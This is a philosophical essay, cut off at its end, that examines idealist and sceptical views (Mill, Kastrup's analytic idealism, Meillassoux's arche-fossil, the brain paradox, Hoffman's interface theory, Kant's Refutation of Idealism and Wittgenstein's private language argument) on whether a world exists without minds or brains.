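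While you are out, then, a possibility of seeing ash replaces the possibility of warmth and light. Your friend does not have your sensations, but she has the same possibilities, since any evidence that you would see ash if you looked is also evidence that she would. Mill also thought that Calcutta would still exist if everyone there suddenly died, because he would still have the sensations of Calcutta if he were transported there.

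He argued that this is all people mean by matter. They think they mean more because the possibilities last while sensations come and go, and because they tend to assume that a separate name stands for a separate thing. If he was right, people would believe in something behind their sensations whether or not it was there. Their belief would then be weaker evidence for matter, but it could still be true.

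Possibilities usually depend on something actual. A wine glass could shatter because of the way its atoms are bonded, but Mill's possibilities depend on nothing actual. David Chalmers, in *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, considers this the most important objection to the view. A table looks one way from here and another way from the door, and it will look much the same tomorrow. Realists explain these facts by saying there is one table. If possible experiences are basic, each fact is basic too, and it is a remarkable coincidence that they all fit together.

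Chalmers discusses a reply by Michael Pelczar, who explains most of the possibilities in terms of a smaller set that makes up the laws of nature and the universe's starting conditions. This smaller set is still enormous. Pelczar admits the complexity is a disadvantage, but thinks theories with a separate physical world have worse problems. Someone could instead posit an unknown reality behind the possibilities, but then it is tempting to call that reality the physical world.

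Mill's view is also hard to state without presupposing physical things. "If I were in Calcutta" mentions a city and, presumably, my body. To avoid this, Mill would have to say something like "If I had the sensations of travelling to Calcutta, I would then have the sensations of being there." But I could dream of boarding the right ship and then find myself in Paris. To exclude dreams, he has to specify that the journey is real, and a real journey is one of the things he was trying to explain.

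Finally, a possible sensation has to be possible for someone. Mill tried to analyse the mind in a similar way, but Alan Ryan, in his introduction to *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy* (1979), calls Mill's analysis of personal identity "confessedly abortive". Without an account of minds, it is unclear what Mill's possible sensations would be in a universe where nobody had ever lived.

### Whose experience is basic

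Chalmers classifies idealist theories by whose experience is basic. In macro-idealism, the basic experiences belong to people and perhaps other animals. Mill's theory has elements of this, as does Berkeley's if we leave out God. In micro-idealism, they belong to tiny things such as quarks and photons. In cosmic idealism, they belong to a single mind, which might be God or the universe as a whole.

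Micro-idealists and cosmic idealists can say that a fire keeps burning while you are away because the experiences that make it up continue without you. On these views, the equations of physics describe how those experiences change. Chalmers calls such views "realist idealism" because they hold that the physical world exists independently of our observations, though its nature is surprising.

The case for these idealist views begins with the fact that physics describes what things do, not what they are like in themselves. For example, it describes how an electron's mass affects its motion, but not what the electron itself is like. Consciousness is the one thing we seem to know from the inside, and it is hard to explain in physical terms, so perhaps it is also what electrons are like in themselves. This is a guess from a single example, which gives us some reason to believe it, but not much.

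Micro-idealism has trouble explaining distance. If two particles are a metre apart and only the experiences of particles are fundamentally real, then the metre must somehow be a relation between one particle's experiences and the other's, and it is hard to imagine what that relation could be. It is also hard to see how the experiences of countless particles could combine into one person's headache, a difficulty philosophers call the combination problem. Chalmers says he knows of no philosopher who is committed to micro-idealism.

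A single cosmic mind makes distance easier to understand, since two patches of colour in one person's visual field are already apart. It also fits quantum mechanics better, because in that theory some properties belong to whole systems rather than to each particle. However, a mind whose experiences only follow the laws of physics would do little or no reasoning or valuing, and it is not obvious why it should count as a mind. Cosmic idealists could attribute further thoughts to it, but these might not help explain the world we observe.

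Chalmers thinks cosmic idealism is the most promising form of idealism. He does not claim that it is plausible, but he doesn't find any other theory of how mind and body are related plausible either.

### Kastrup's divided mind

The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup defends a form of cosmic idealism he calls analytic idealism. In his view, there is one universal consciousness, and every living organism, down to the amoeba, is a part of it that has become cut off from the rest. He compares this to dissociation, a disruption in how a person's thoughts, memories and feelings normally connect. In dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, a patient has several distinct personalities, known as alters.

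Kastrup (2018), in *The Universe in Consciousness*, uses "thoughts" to mean all the experiences of the universal mind except perceptions. These thoughts affect an organism at its boundary, which we see as its skin, eyes and other sense organs, and the organism experiences the effect as perception. Suppose you go out leaving a fire burning, and later you and a friend both see the ash. On this view, you see the same ash because the same thoughts surround you both, and the fire burned down because those thoughts kept changing while you were out.

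Idealists hold that ash is made of thoughts, yet nobody can turn it back into wood by wishing. Kastrup (2017), in *On the Plausibility of Idealism*, points out that people cannot control their dreams or many of their own thoughts either. He takes the laws of nature to be patterns built into the universal mind, and argues that this is no more mysterious than laws built into a physical universe.

Kastrup also claims that his theory is simpler than physicalism, the view that reality is fundamentally physical. He argues that physicalists add a new kind of thing, matter, whereas he only extends consciousness beyond what we can see, just as we infer that the Earth continues beyond the horizon. But the land beyond the horizon is much like the land in front of us, while Kastrup's universal mind is very different from any mind we know. It had no perceptions before there were organisms, and he does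 not claim that it can understand anything. He also needs some rule for when part of the mind splits off, in addition to the laws of physics.

### How one mind could become many

Suppose you have a toothache and I do not. If we are both the universal mind, then the same mind seems to both have a toothache and not have one.

Chalmers describes a way to avoid this contradiction. On this view, the universal mind has the toothache and so, strictly speaking, do I, but I can't access it in my present guise. He considers this coherent and worth taking seriously, but it means we are wrong about nearly all of our own experience. I might own a painting I have forgotten, but it is much harder to believe that I have a toothache I can't feel.

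Alternatively, you and I could be different parts of the universal mind. But parts of a mind don't usually seem to be minds themselves. My visual experiences are part of my mind, but there doesn't seem to be a second person who has only those experiences. We can also apparently conceive of a universal mind having all its experiences without anyone else existing. If whatever we can conceive of is possible, those experiences are not enough to produce you and me. A cosmic idealist could reject that premise, just as realists reject Berkeley's assumption that whatever is inconceivable is impossible.

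Kastrup says both that alters are different subjects and that their separation is an illusion. He pictures a mind as a network in which each thought can evoke others. In dissociation, part of the network becomes disconnected, so thoughts on one side can no longer evoke thoughts on the other. He compares dissociated thoughts to database entries that no search can reach because they are missing from the index. This would explain why I cannot read your mind, but not why there is a separate subject on each side.

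### What clinical dissociation can support

Kastrup uses psychiatric cases to argue that one mind can become many. In 2015, Hans Strasburger and Bruno Waldvogel reported on a German woman with dissociative identity disorder, some of whose alters said they were blind. When a blind alter was in control, recordings did not show the brain activity normally associated with sight, even though her eyes were open. The activity returned when a sighted alter took over. In 2014, Yolanda Schlumpf and colleagues found differences between the brain scans of patients with the disorder and those of actors simulating it. Kastrup also cites the older case of "Miss Beauchamp", one of whose alters reportedly stayed active while another was interacting with the world.

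The brain studies suggest that these patients are not just acting, and that dissociation can cut a person off from something as basic as sight. The Beauchamp case bears more directly on whether two alters can be conscious at once, but it is harder to interpret because others can judge whether a hidden alter is conscious only from what the patient says and does. Philosophers also disagree about whether such patients contain several subjects or, as Chalmers says many believe, one fragmented subject.

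All these patients had brains, and a physicalist can explain their dissociation as something that happened in those brains. The cases therefore give no evidence that a mind without a brain can split. Scientific American's *Could Multiple Personality Disorder Explain Life, the Universe and Everything?*, an article on Kastrup's theory, argues that if something analogous happens to a universal mind, we may all be its alters. Studying patients can make the analogy clearer, but it cannot show that a universal mind exists.

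The blogger Peter Hankins, whom Kastrup quotes in *Response to Peter Hankins* (2018), asked why a patient's alters do not each get a new body if bodies are what dissociation looks like. Kastrup's theory suggests that dissociation in a patient looks like a pattern of brain activity, whereas dissociation in the universal mind looks like a living body. This answer is consistent, but it weakens the analogy between alters and people, because two people can look at each other and a patient's alters do not ordinarily meet that way.

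### A crystal older than life

Geologists can date some rocks by their zircon crystals, which take in uranium but almost no lead as they form. The uranium slowly decays into lead, and half of the most common kind decays in about 4.5 billion years. A crystal that now contains nearly as many atoms of the resulting lead as of that uranium is about 4.4 billion years old.

The French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux uses the term "arche-fossil", which Ray Brassier defines in *The Enigma of Realism* as a material that bears traces of something earlier than life. An ordinary fossil is a weaker example, because a trilobite may also have been an observer.

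In *After Finitude* (2006), Meillassoux used arche-fossils to criticise what he called correlationism, the view that we have access only to the relation between thought and reality, and never to either on its own. This includes the position of philosophers who accept that there is a reality beyond experience but think we can know only the world as it appears to us. Muller reduces the argument to two claims:

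- Without subjects, there is no world.
- Subjects came into existence in the world.

Meillassoux concluded that correlationism conflicts with science, because science implies that there was a world before there were subjects, and correlationism seems to imply that there was not.

One reply is that statements about the distant past are really about the evidence we have now. In a passage that Muller quotes, the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty similarly says that the cloud of gas from which the Earth formed lies "in front of us in the cultural world" and not behind us. But as *Meillassoux's Virtual Future* points out, cosmologists who date the universe to 13.5 billion years ago do not mean 13.5 billion years ago "for us". Destroying all the old crystals would not make the Earth any younger. Besides, the lead is evidence of a crystal's age only if uranium really was decaying all that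 time, so anyone who denies the decay loses this reason for accepting the date.

A follower of Mill could say that somebody *would have* seen the crystal form if they had been there. According to Muller, Meillassoux allows this reply for distant places, such as the far side of the Moon, but not for the time before life. He thinks the question about that time is how an experienced world came to exist at all.

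Muller replies that "without subjects, there is no world" has two meanings. The first is that the world exists only at times when subjects exist, which the crystal disproves. The second is that the world, taken as a whole from beginning to end, exists only if there are subjects somewhere in it. The crystal is compatible with this second meaning because subjects did eventually appear. Muller argues that correlationists need only the second claim, so they do not contradict themselves.

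This answers the charge of contradiction, but its consequences are hard to accept. Suppose that a series of collisions had sterilised the Earth before life began, and that life never arose anywhere else. On Muller's second reading, there would then have been no Earth for anything to collide with. Whether the crystal formed would depend on what happened about a billion years later. The physicist John Wheeler also thought that later observers help determine what happened in the past, though his reasons came from quantum mechanics. Correlationists can say that life did not *cause* the Earth to form and that the dependence is of another kind, but they still have to explain what kind.

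Idealists who believe in a wider mind have an easier answer, since the crystal could have formed in that mind. Kastrup says the argument based on the time before life assumes what it needs to prove, that consciousness began with living things. He is right that the crystal does not refute him, but it does not support him either. It contains evidence of uranium, which would have decayed in the same way whether or not a universal mind was thinking.

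### If nothing had ever lived

To see which of these theories make the universe depend on human or animal consciousness, suppose that nothing had ever lived anywhere.

| Theory | What would there be in place of our Moon? |
|---|---|
| Berkeley's idealism | A Moon in God's mind |
| Mill's theory | A possibility of seeing a Moon, with nobody to see it |
| Micro-idealism | A Moon made of the experiences of tiny particles |
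| Kastrup's idealism | Thoughts that would have looked like a Moon to an animal |
| Correlationism, as Muller restates it | Nothing, if only living things count as subjects |

Only the last theory clearly makes the Moon depend on living things. It is consistent, and so is Berkeley's idealism, though he needed better arguments for God. Micro-idealism contains no obvious contradiction either, but nobody has explained how tiny experiences combine. Mill's theory does worst on the second test of coherence, because it is hard to describe his possibilities without mentioning the physical things they are supposed to replace.

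Kastrup's theory is consistent if a mind can have an experience in one guise and lack access to it in another. It might still be self-undermining, because he holds that perceptions evolved to help organisms survive and do not show the world as it is, yet his evidence from brain scans reached him through perception. He answers that perceptions are like icons on a computer screen, which look nothing like the files they stand for but still correspond to them. A scan could then reliably show that two brains differ without showing what either is in itself. The theory therefore seems to pass the third test, as long as the correspondence is good.

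On Kastrup's view, whether a lifeless universe would contain a Moon depends partly on what "Moon" means. He usually reserves "physical" for what organisms perceive, so in that sense there was no physical universe before life. But he also told the Blog of the APA, in its *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), that we share "a common environment independent of us all". If "the Moon" refers to the part of that environment we perceive as a pale disc, it existed before any animal had eyes. Kastrup would then agree with realists that the Moon exists independently of us, but disagree about what it is made of.

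## The argument that there is no proof of a world without a brain

Kastrup agrees with realists that something existed before there were brains, but a sceptic can ask how anyone could prove it. Every measurement ends with somebody reading the result, every photograph with somebody looking at it, and every mathematical proof with somebody following the steps. All evidence ends in a brain, so it may seem that none could show that a world exists apart from brains.

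The sceptic argues that instruments cannot prove the world exists unobserved, because a brain still has to perceive their results. Suppose a camera photographs the Moon at three in the morning while you are asleep, and you see the picture at breakfast. The picture seems to show that the Moon was there while nobody was watching. The sceptic replies that you have only the experience of seeing a picture at breakfast, and that you observed neither the Moon nor the camera at three o'clock. You could check the time recorded in the file, or compare your picture with one from a neighbour's camera, but you would have to look at those too.

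### Proofs and the things they prove

The sceptic's reasoning runs two claims together:

- Every proof needs a brain to take it in.
- Everything that anyone proves needs a brain in order to exist.

It is hard to deny that every proof needs a brain. But it does not follow that the world needs one, which would make even the Moon depend on brains. In the same way, photographing the Grand Canyon takes a camera, but the canyon would exist without one. A geologist needs a brain to work out that a zircon crystal is 4.4 billion years old, but her finding is that the crystal formed before there were any brains.

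A more careful sceptic can drop the second claim and say only that your breakfast would have been the same if the Moon and the camera had come into existence when you woke up. That is true, so the picture does not prove that the Moon was there at three o'clock if a proof has to exclude every alternative. But by that standard you can't prove that you had dinner last night, or that anybody else has a brain. By a more ordinary standard, the picture is good evidence that the Moon was there if a lasting Moon explains the picture better than the alternatives.

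### A real organ or an appearance

The original version of the argument refers to brains, which causes a problem because a brain is a physical thing. The careful version can be stated without them.

If the brain is a real organ, then at least one physical thing exists whether or not anyone perceives it, since hardly anyone has seen their own brain. A brain soon dies without oxygen, so there must also be blood, lungs and air.

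If the brain is only an appearance, the sceptic has no reason left to say that experience depends on it. Doctors learned about this dependence from strokes, head injuries and anaesthetics, and they assumed that patients had brains even when nobody was looking at them. A brain appears only while a surgeon has the skull open or a scan is on the screen, but the patient's experience goes on for decades.

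In *Brain, Mind, World*, Zahavi (2018) poses a dilemma for neuroscientists and philosophers who hold that the brain constructs the whole world of experience. If the brain is also a construct, they are explaining constructs by appealing to another construct. If it isn't, they need to explain why the brain alone, of all the things people see and touch, is as it seems.

The sceptic could avoid the dilemma by saying "mind" instead of "brain". This is consistent, but the argument is then Descartes's, and neuroscience no longer supports it.

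The sceptic could also assume that experience depends on brains only for the sake of argument, and fairly ask whether realists, who do believe it, contradict themselves. Realists believe that light from the Moon reaches the eye, the brain processes the signals, and the person then sees the Moon. These beliefs are consistent. They do imply that a person could be wrong about the Moon if something interfered with their brain, but realists never claimed to be infallible. Zahavi notes that the processing in between need not cut us off from things, and may be what makes it possible to experience them. Similarly, someone with a hearing aid still hears her daughter's voice.

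### Schopenhauer's brain

The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer faced the same dilemma. He began his main work with "The world is my representation", by which he meant that objects exist only for a subject who perceives or thinks of them. But he also knew the work of the French physiologists and wrote that everything material has passed through the "machinery and fabrication of the brain".

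The historian of philosophy Eduard Zeller objected that these claims are circular, because Schopenhauer made representations a product of the brain and the brain a product of representation (quoted in Uchôas, 2022, *O problema da relação intelecto-cérebro na obra de Schopenhauer*). German philosophers call this the brain paradox. Birnbacher explains in *Schopenhauer und die moderne Neurophilosophie* that if the brain is one of my representations, it cannot be the source of them all, because it would then have to be its own source.

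Uchôas defends Schopenhauer by arguing that he described the world from two standpoints and said neither was complete. From the inside, the world is what appears to a subject. From the outside, the subject is an animal that needs a brain to find food. Birnbacher knows that Schopenhauer tried to separate levels in this way, but thinks it failed.

Schopenhauer's two standpoints conflict over which depends on the other, the brain or representations. Holding two standpoints is harmless when they are compatible, as when a chemist treats a banknote as paper and a shopkeeper treats it as money. Schopenhauer had a better reply in his doctrine that everything we perceive is the outward appearance of something he called the will. The will would then produce my representations, and it would look like a brain when someone opens my skull. This removes the circularity, but only by adding something that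 exists beyond all representation.

Physiologists reached the paradox through laboratory work. According to Zahavi, Hermann von Helmholtz argued that sensations are signs of outside objects and need not resemble them any more than a word resembles the thing it names. He inferred that the objects exist from the principle that every effect has a cause. In 1866 Friedrich Albert Lange pointed out that this reasoning also applies to eyes, nerves and brains. We know about them by seeing and touching them, so they too are only signs of something unknown. Lange concluded that materialism becomes a form of idealism when thought through. Later in the century the physicist Ernst Mach dropped the unknown causes and kept only the sensations.

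### Roth's two brains

The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth offers a modern solution in *The “Material” and the “Mental” as Brain Constructs* (2015). He distinguishes "actuality", the world as we experience it, from "reality", the world that exists independently of consciousness. The brains he studies in his laboratory belong to actuality, so they are constructs of his own brain. They do not produce anybody's mind, because "constructs do not construct". Real neurons produce minds, but we have no access to them.

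This breaks the circle. If you photograph yourself in a mirror, the picture will probably include a camera. That camera is only a patch of colour and did not take the picture, but there is no paradox, because the picture also shows you roughly what did.

However, you know this because you have handled cameras as well as pictures of them. Someone who had only seen pictures could infer that something produced them, but not that it had a lens. Roth is in the same position with brains. He says we may hope that real neurons are not very different from the ones we see under a microscope, but he admits that nobody can prove that they produce consciousness. Calling them neurons seems optimistic, because for all Roth can show they might be Schopenhauer's will or an idea in the mind of Berkeley's God. The article *Das Gehirnparadox* defends a similar solution more cautiously, saying that the brain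 we observe is only an appearance of whatever the real basis of consciousness is.

In Roth's theory, a world exists apart from experience and our minds come from it, so the theory does not support doubts about whether such a world exists.

### Fuchs's doctor and patient

The psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs objects that theories like Roth's lead to "neuro-solipsism", in which each person is confined to a world inside their own head. In *Hirnwelt oder Lebenswelt?*, Fuchs (2011) imagines a patient who shows a doctor his painful foot. The doctor looks where the patient is pointing and finds the injury there. If each brain produced its own private space, Fuchs argues, there would be no single foot for them both to look at, and no single piece of paper when the doctor handed over a prescription.

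Roth can answer that two people in different houses can watch the same football match on television. Each sees only their own screen, yet they can argue about the same goal because both screens show the same match. Likewise, one real foot could cause both the doctor's experience and the patient's. The objection works better against someone who denies that there is a real foot, though a determined solipsist would say that the doctor is also an appearance, since people in dreams sometimes find what we point at.

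Fuchs makes a stronger argument when he asks how neuroscientists know what they know. He argues that nobody could study the physiology of vision without knowing what seeing is and being able to talk about it with other people who see. To find out which brain activity goes with pain, a scientist has to ask people whether it hurts. Most of us have never seen our own brains, and we believe we have them because anatomists found brains in other people's heads. So a solipsist who says "There is nothing but what my brain produces" is relying on what other people have reported, though on that view those people do not exist.

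In his later lecture slides, *Warum die Wirklichkeit nicht im Gehirn ist*, Fuchs (2021) also turns the word "construct" against his opponents. He thinks the particles and fields of physics are the constructs, which scientists abstract from the world that people perceive together, and that it makes no sense to call them more real than that world. A realist can agree that a table is as real as its electrons. But physicists did not make electrons by abstracting them, any more than the geologist made the crystal by working out its age.

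### Reality as a controlled hallucination

Some neuroscientists now say that reality is a "controlled hallucination". The idea draws on a theory called predictive processing, which Thompson explains in *Reality is not a controlled hallucination* with an example from the philosopher Alva Noë. You wake in the dark during a power cut and feel your way towards a torch, guided by your memory of the room. When you stub your toe on some furniture, you correct your mental map and carry on. According to the theory, your brain does something like this all the time. It predicts the signals from the senses, and when a prediction is wrong, it revises its model of the world or moves the body so that the signals fit the prediction better.

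The theory does not imply that we are out of touch with the world. The furniture in the example is real, and without it nothing would control the hallucination. The philosopher Andy Clark has used the phrase "controlled hallucination" himself, but in *Perception As Controlled Hallucination* (2019) he suggests reversing it and calling hallucination "a kind of uncontrolled perception", which makes perception the normal case and hallucination a failure of it.

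Others draw a more sceptical conclusion. According to Zahavi, Jakob Hohwy holds that our own bodies are as hidden from us as distant galaxies, and Thomas Metzinger claims that the evening sky has no colour and there is only radiation out there. Zahavi asks how Metzinger can be so sure of the radiation when physicists learned about it through their senses.

Thompson thinks it is a mistake to conclude that perception happens inside the brain just because it needs one. He compares this to thinking that flying happens inside a bird's wings. He also thinks the theory is circular, because the brain that produces the hallucination would itself be part of it.

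In his 2026 reply to Thompson, *"Reality is a controlled hallucination" is not incoherent*, the philosopher Jan Westerhoff divides the charge of circularity into a problem about existence and a problem about knowledge. The first problem is that a brain must exist before it can produce a model of the world, so if the brain is part of that model, it seems that it must exist before itself. The second is that if our knowledge of the brain is also part of the hallucination, the theory undermines itself.

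Westerhoff's solution is to give up the assumption that the theory describes a real brain. On this view, we know only the tables and the brain in the model, and a scientific theory is a tool for intervening in the world, not a description of it.

This is consistent. Sailors can navigate by supposing that the stars are fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth, without believing that the sphere exists. A neuroscientist could likewise suppose that the brain generates the world, and use this to predict what a patient will see when an electrode stimulates a certain spot. But a safe voyage does not show that the stars are on a sphere. Similarly, if neuroscience is only a tool, its success cannot show that reality is a hallucination, or that there is no world without a brain.

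### Perception tuned to fitness

Many realists reply that evolution must have made our senses fairly accurate, because animals that failed to notice cliffs and predators left fewer descendants. Zahavi objects that this argument is circular, since biologists relied on their senses to develop the theory of evolution. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman objects that natural selection favours useful perceptions, and that these are almost never true.

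Hoffman's interface theory of perception is that objects are like the icons on a computer screen, a comparison Kastrup also uses. An icon hides the circuitry and lets you use the computer without understanding it. Hoffman thinks space, time and physical objects are icons of this kind, so brains must be icons too.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020), Prakash, Fields, Hoffman and colleagues imagine a creature that eats something called "stuph" and sees only light grey and dark grey. If more stuph is always better, it helps to see large amounts as light grey and small amounts as dark. But if a medium amount is best, the creature does better if it sees medium amounts as light grey, and both too little and too much as dark. Its colours no longer follow the order of the amounts, but it can use them to decide where to eat. Oxygen is a real example of something that is best in medium amounts,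 since too little and too much can both kill us.

Hoffman and his colleagues also proved what they call the fitness-beats-truth theorem, which compares two ways of choosing under uncertainty. An animal using the truth strategy works out the most probable state of the world and acts on the payoff of that state. An animal using the fitness strategy averages the payoffs of all the possible states, weighted by their probability. Suppose 60% of brown mushrooms are nourishing, with a payoff of 1, and 40% are poisonous, with a payoff of −10. The first animal decides a brown mushroom is probably nourishing and eats it. The second works out an average payoff of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4 and leaves it alone. The fitness strategy never does worse on average, and the selection pressure against the truth strategy grows as the world or the senses become more complex.

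The truth strategy loses this contest because it settles on the most likely answer and ignores the chance that it is wrong. This is not really a defeat for truth, since an animal that knew the true odds would also leave the mushroom alone.

A critic quoted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) makes a related point about Hoffman's computer simulations, in which creatures tuned to fitness drive out creatures tuned to truth. The winners represent payoffs truthfully and the losers represent resources truthfully, in a game designed so that more resources don't always bring a higher payoff. Prakash and colleagues deny that perceptions have to be accurate even about payoffs, because a simple rule of thumb is enough if it beats the competition. They are right that evolution doesn't guarantee such accuracy, but the creature that sees medium amounts of stuph as light grey does well because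 its colours separate good meals from bad ones.

### Are all payoffs equally likely?

Prakash and colleagues count the possible ways to assign payoffs to things in the world, to show that payoffs usually do not follow the order of those things.

Four different payoffs can be assigned to four amounts of water, from a drop to a flood, in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. In one, the payoff rises with every increase in water, and in another it falls with every increase. If all 24 are equally likely, the chance that the payoffs preserve or reverse the order of the amounts is 2 in 24, or 1 in 12. For ten amounts there are 3,628,800 ways, and still only two preserve or reverse the order, so the chance is 1 in 1,814,400.

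Prakash and colleagues count slightly differently. They let several states share a payoff and require at least one state to have the highest payoff value. This makes the chance about 1 in 67,000 for ten states and ten payoff values. The chance still approaches zero as the number of states increases, and they prove similar results for other kinds of structure, such as the symmetries involved in rotating an object.

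All this assumes that every assignment of payoffs is equally likely. Prakash and colleagues defend this as the only unbiased choice, and say that anyone who prefers a different assumption must explain why natural selection requires it.

Their own example suggests an explanation. The payoff of oxygen rises to a peak and then falls. It does not jump up and down at random, because a body that can survive on one amount can usually survive on slightly more or slightly less. If every ordering were equally likely, smooth patterns like this would be very rare:

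| States of the world | Possible orderings of payoffs | Orderings that only rise or only fall | Orderings with a single peak, including those that only rise or only fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 2 (1 in 12) | 8 (1 in 3) |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 2 (1 in 1,814,400) | 512 (about 1 in 7,100) |

Prakash and colleagues offer oxygen, ultraviolet light and blood sugar as typical cases, and in all three the payoff has a single peak. Finding three such cases would be an extraordinary coincidence if the counting assumption were true. They also consider the reply that payoffs may nearly preserve the order of the world, and answer that payoffs would come equally close to preserving countless orders that are not in the world. This may be true, but it does not make the counting assumption any more likely.

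Even when payoffs peak in the middle, perceiving the true order can be useful. Bathwater, for example, is unpleasant if it is too hot or too cold. Someone who could feel only "pleasant" and "unpleasant" would know that something was wrong but not which tap to turn. Leslie Allan similarly argues, in a list of objections on the website Rational Realm, that Hoffman's simulations are accurate only for very simple organisms with a single source of information.

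Most animals also have more than one need. Prakash and colleagues note that eucalyptus leaves feed a hungry koala, do nothing for one looking for a mate, and poison a human, to show that payoffs depend on the animal as well as the world. But the example also suggests that an animal with many needs would do well to recognise the leaf and then work out what it is good for at the moment.

### Whether Hoffman's argument undermines itself

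Hoffman's argument starts from evolution, which biologists learned about by studying fossils, finches and DNA. If physical objects are only icons, these are too. Bagwell (2023), in *Debunking interface theory*, argues that Hoffman's scepticism is self-defeating because it rules out the organisms, resources and genes that Darwin's theory is about.

Prakash and colleagues answer that evolution has an abstract core, known as Universal Darwinism, in which things vary and the more successful variants persist. This core involves no organisms or DNA, and some people have applied it to music and languages. Bagwell replies that it leads Hoffman into a fatal dilemma. One difficulty is that the core describes only what happens if things vary and compete in this way. We need evidence to conclude that our own senses developed like this, and that evidence is the fossils, finches and DNA.

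Hoffman has also replied directly to his critics in *There will never be a theory of everything*, where he says that scientific theories are never final and lead to their own replacement. Evolution would then lead us to a deeper theory, as Newton's theory of gravity led to Einstein's. But when physicists replaced Newton's theory, they kept the observations of the planets that had supported it, whereas Hoffman also casts doubt on the observations that support evolution. He could keep them as facts about icons, just as a computer user can learn that dragging a file to the bin makes it disappear. But someone who knew only this would not know how the computer was built, and Hoffman wants to explain how our interface came about.

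Prakash and colleagues also draw a more modest conclusion, that without further assumptions about payoffs, natural selection gives us no reason to think that our perceptions are accurate. This conclusion does not undermine itself, because it is only about what people who already believe in evolution may infer from it. Realists can accept it and add such an assumption, for example that similar conditions usually have similar payoffs.

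The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* complains that Hoffman's theory ends in solipsism. This seems unfair, because Hoffman believes in many minds. *Hoffman's Conscious Realism* (Allan, 2022) reports that he thinks only conscious agents really exist, but that is a separate theory, and the argument from evolution does not establish it. The payoff function in that argument assigns a value to each state of the world, so there has to be a world for it to apply to. If the argument worked, it would show that whatever was in front of your camera at three in the morning is nothing like the Moon you see in the picture, but not that nothing was there.

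## Whether solipsism presupposes the world it denies

A solipsist would say that there was no Moon, no camera and no night when the picture was taken, only her experience of looking at it over breakfast. Some philosophers think they can answer her without any evidence about moons or cameras. They use transcendental arguments, which start from something she accepts, such as that she has thoughts or remembers yesterday, and try to show that it would be impossible without a world outside her mind. If one of these arguments works, she can't consistently accept its starting point and deny that such a world exists.

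### Kant on the order of experiences

In 1787 Immanuel Kant added a short proof, the *Refutation of Idealism*, to his *Critique of Pure Reason*. He directed it at Descartes's position that a person's own existence is certain while everything in space around them is open to doubt. Kant thought this position reasonable for anyone who had not yet seen a proof that things in space exist.

He started from the fact that people know the order of their own experiences. Suppose you had a haircut and phoned your sister yesterday, and somebody asks which came first. Memories don't come with timestamps, but you may remember that the sun was shining into the barber's shop and that it was dark when you made the call. You have then used the Sun, which is not one of your experiences, to put two of your experiences in order.

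The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Transcendental Arguments* gives a reconstruction by Georges Dicker, which comes to this:

- I am aware that my experiences occurred in a certain order.
- I can be aware of this only if I perceive something lasting by which to order them.
- None of my own mental states can be this lasting thing.
- Time itself cannot be it either, because nobody perceives time on its own.
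- Therefore, I perceive lasting objects in space outside me.

Kant defended the third line by arguing that whatever he could find in himself was a passing state of mind, which needed something lasting to give it a place in time. The thought "I am" could not provide this, because it contained nothing he could observe lasting, as he could with a solid body.

Kant reversed Descartes's view that we know our own minds directly and have to infer that bodies exist. He concluded that we perceive bodies directly, and that we can know the history of our own minds only by reference to them. He admitted that some of the bodies we seem to perceive are dreams or delusions, but thought that the imagination makes these out of earlier perceptions of real things. His proof, if it works, would therefore show that there is an outside world, but not that any particular thing we seem to perceive, such as the Moon,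 is part of it.

### Clocks inside the mind

In *Causal Refutations of Idealism*, Chignell (2010) imagines a person who hears a tone that rises slowly in pitch throughout her life, or a voice that counts the seconds from her birth to her death. She could tell, without relying on the Sun, that a haircut came before a phone call because the tone was lower during the haircut. Even ordinary memories sometimes contain their own order. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that someone who remembers hearing the word "mad" knows that she did not hear "dam".

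Few memories are like that, and most of us hear no such tone, so Kant's defenders can say that the third line is true of people as they are. Chignell replies that the conclusion would then rest on a contingent fact about human psychology, whereas Kant wanted a proof from necessary truths. This is a serious objection to the argument as a reading of Kant, but it matters less here, because proving that an external world merely happens to exist would be enough to answer the solipsist.

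The second line is more of a problem, because something that only seems to last might be enough. In many video games a sun seems to rise and set, though there is no sun in the game, and a player can remember that she found the key before the treasure because it was still light when she found the key. A solipsist could likewise work out the order of the haircut and the phone call from experiences of sunlight and darkness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection on behalf of Berkeley, whose Sun consists of ideas. It also reports James van Cleve's suggestion that a series of momentary flashes, each showing the date and time, would be enough, in which case nothing would even need to seem to last.

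A defender of Kant could say that the sun in the game is useful only because a computer keeps it moving regularly. The computer does explain why the player's experiences are so orderly, and the solipsist's experiences may need an explanation too. But Kant was trying to show that she could not know the order of her experiences at all without a world outside her, and she can use an orderly series without knowing why it is orderly.

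She could also reject the first line. Russell pointed out that, for all anyone can prove, we came into existence five minutes ago with all our memories. Even if Kant's proof worked, it would show only that objects existed outside me when I had the experiences I now remember. Chignell notes that a demon might have begun deceiving me since then.

If the solipsist doubts her memory, though, she does not know that she had any experiences yesterday, so she can't claim to be a mind with a history. She can only say that there is this experience now.

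### A diary that nobody else could read

Even a solipsist with no past needs words to describe what she is experiencing now. Many philosophers have used an argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) to show that she could not have such words.

Wittgenstein imagined someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever they have a certain sensation. The sensation has no outward signs, so nobody else could find out what "S" stands for. The diarist tries to give "S" a meaning by concentrating on the sensation and resolving to call it "S".

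A week later he has a sensation and writes "S" again. If he has misremembered the first sensation and this one is quite different, he will still think he has used the word correctly, and nothing could show him otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right," from which he concluded that we can't talk about "right" here. If there is no difference between using "S" correctly and seeming to, the diarist has not given it a meaning.

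This is not an argument against secret diaries. Samuel Pepys wrote his in shorthand, and scholars eventually read it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that Wittgenstein had in mind a language that only its inventor could ever understand, because nobody else has access to the things that give its words their meanings. A solipsist's language would seem to be like this, since she thinks all her words are about her own experiences. The argument against her then runs as follows:

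- She has thoughts, such as "Only my experiences exist".
- Nobody can have such thoughts without a language.
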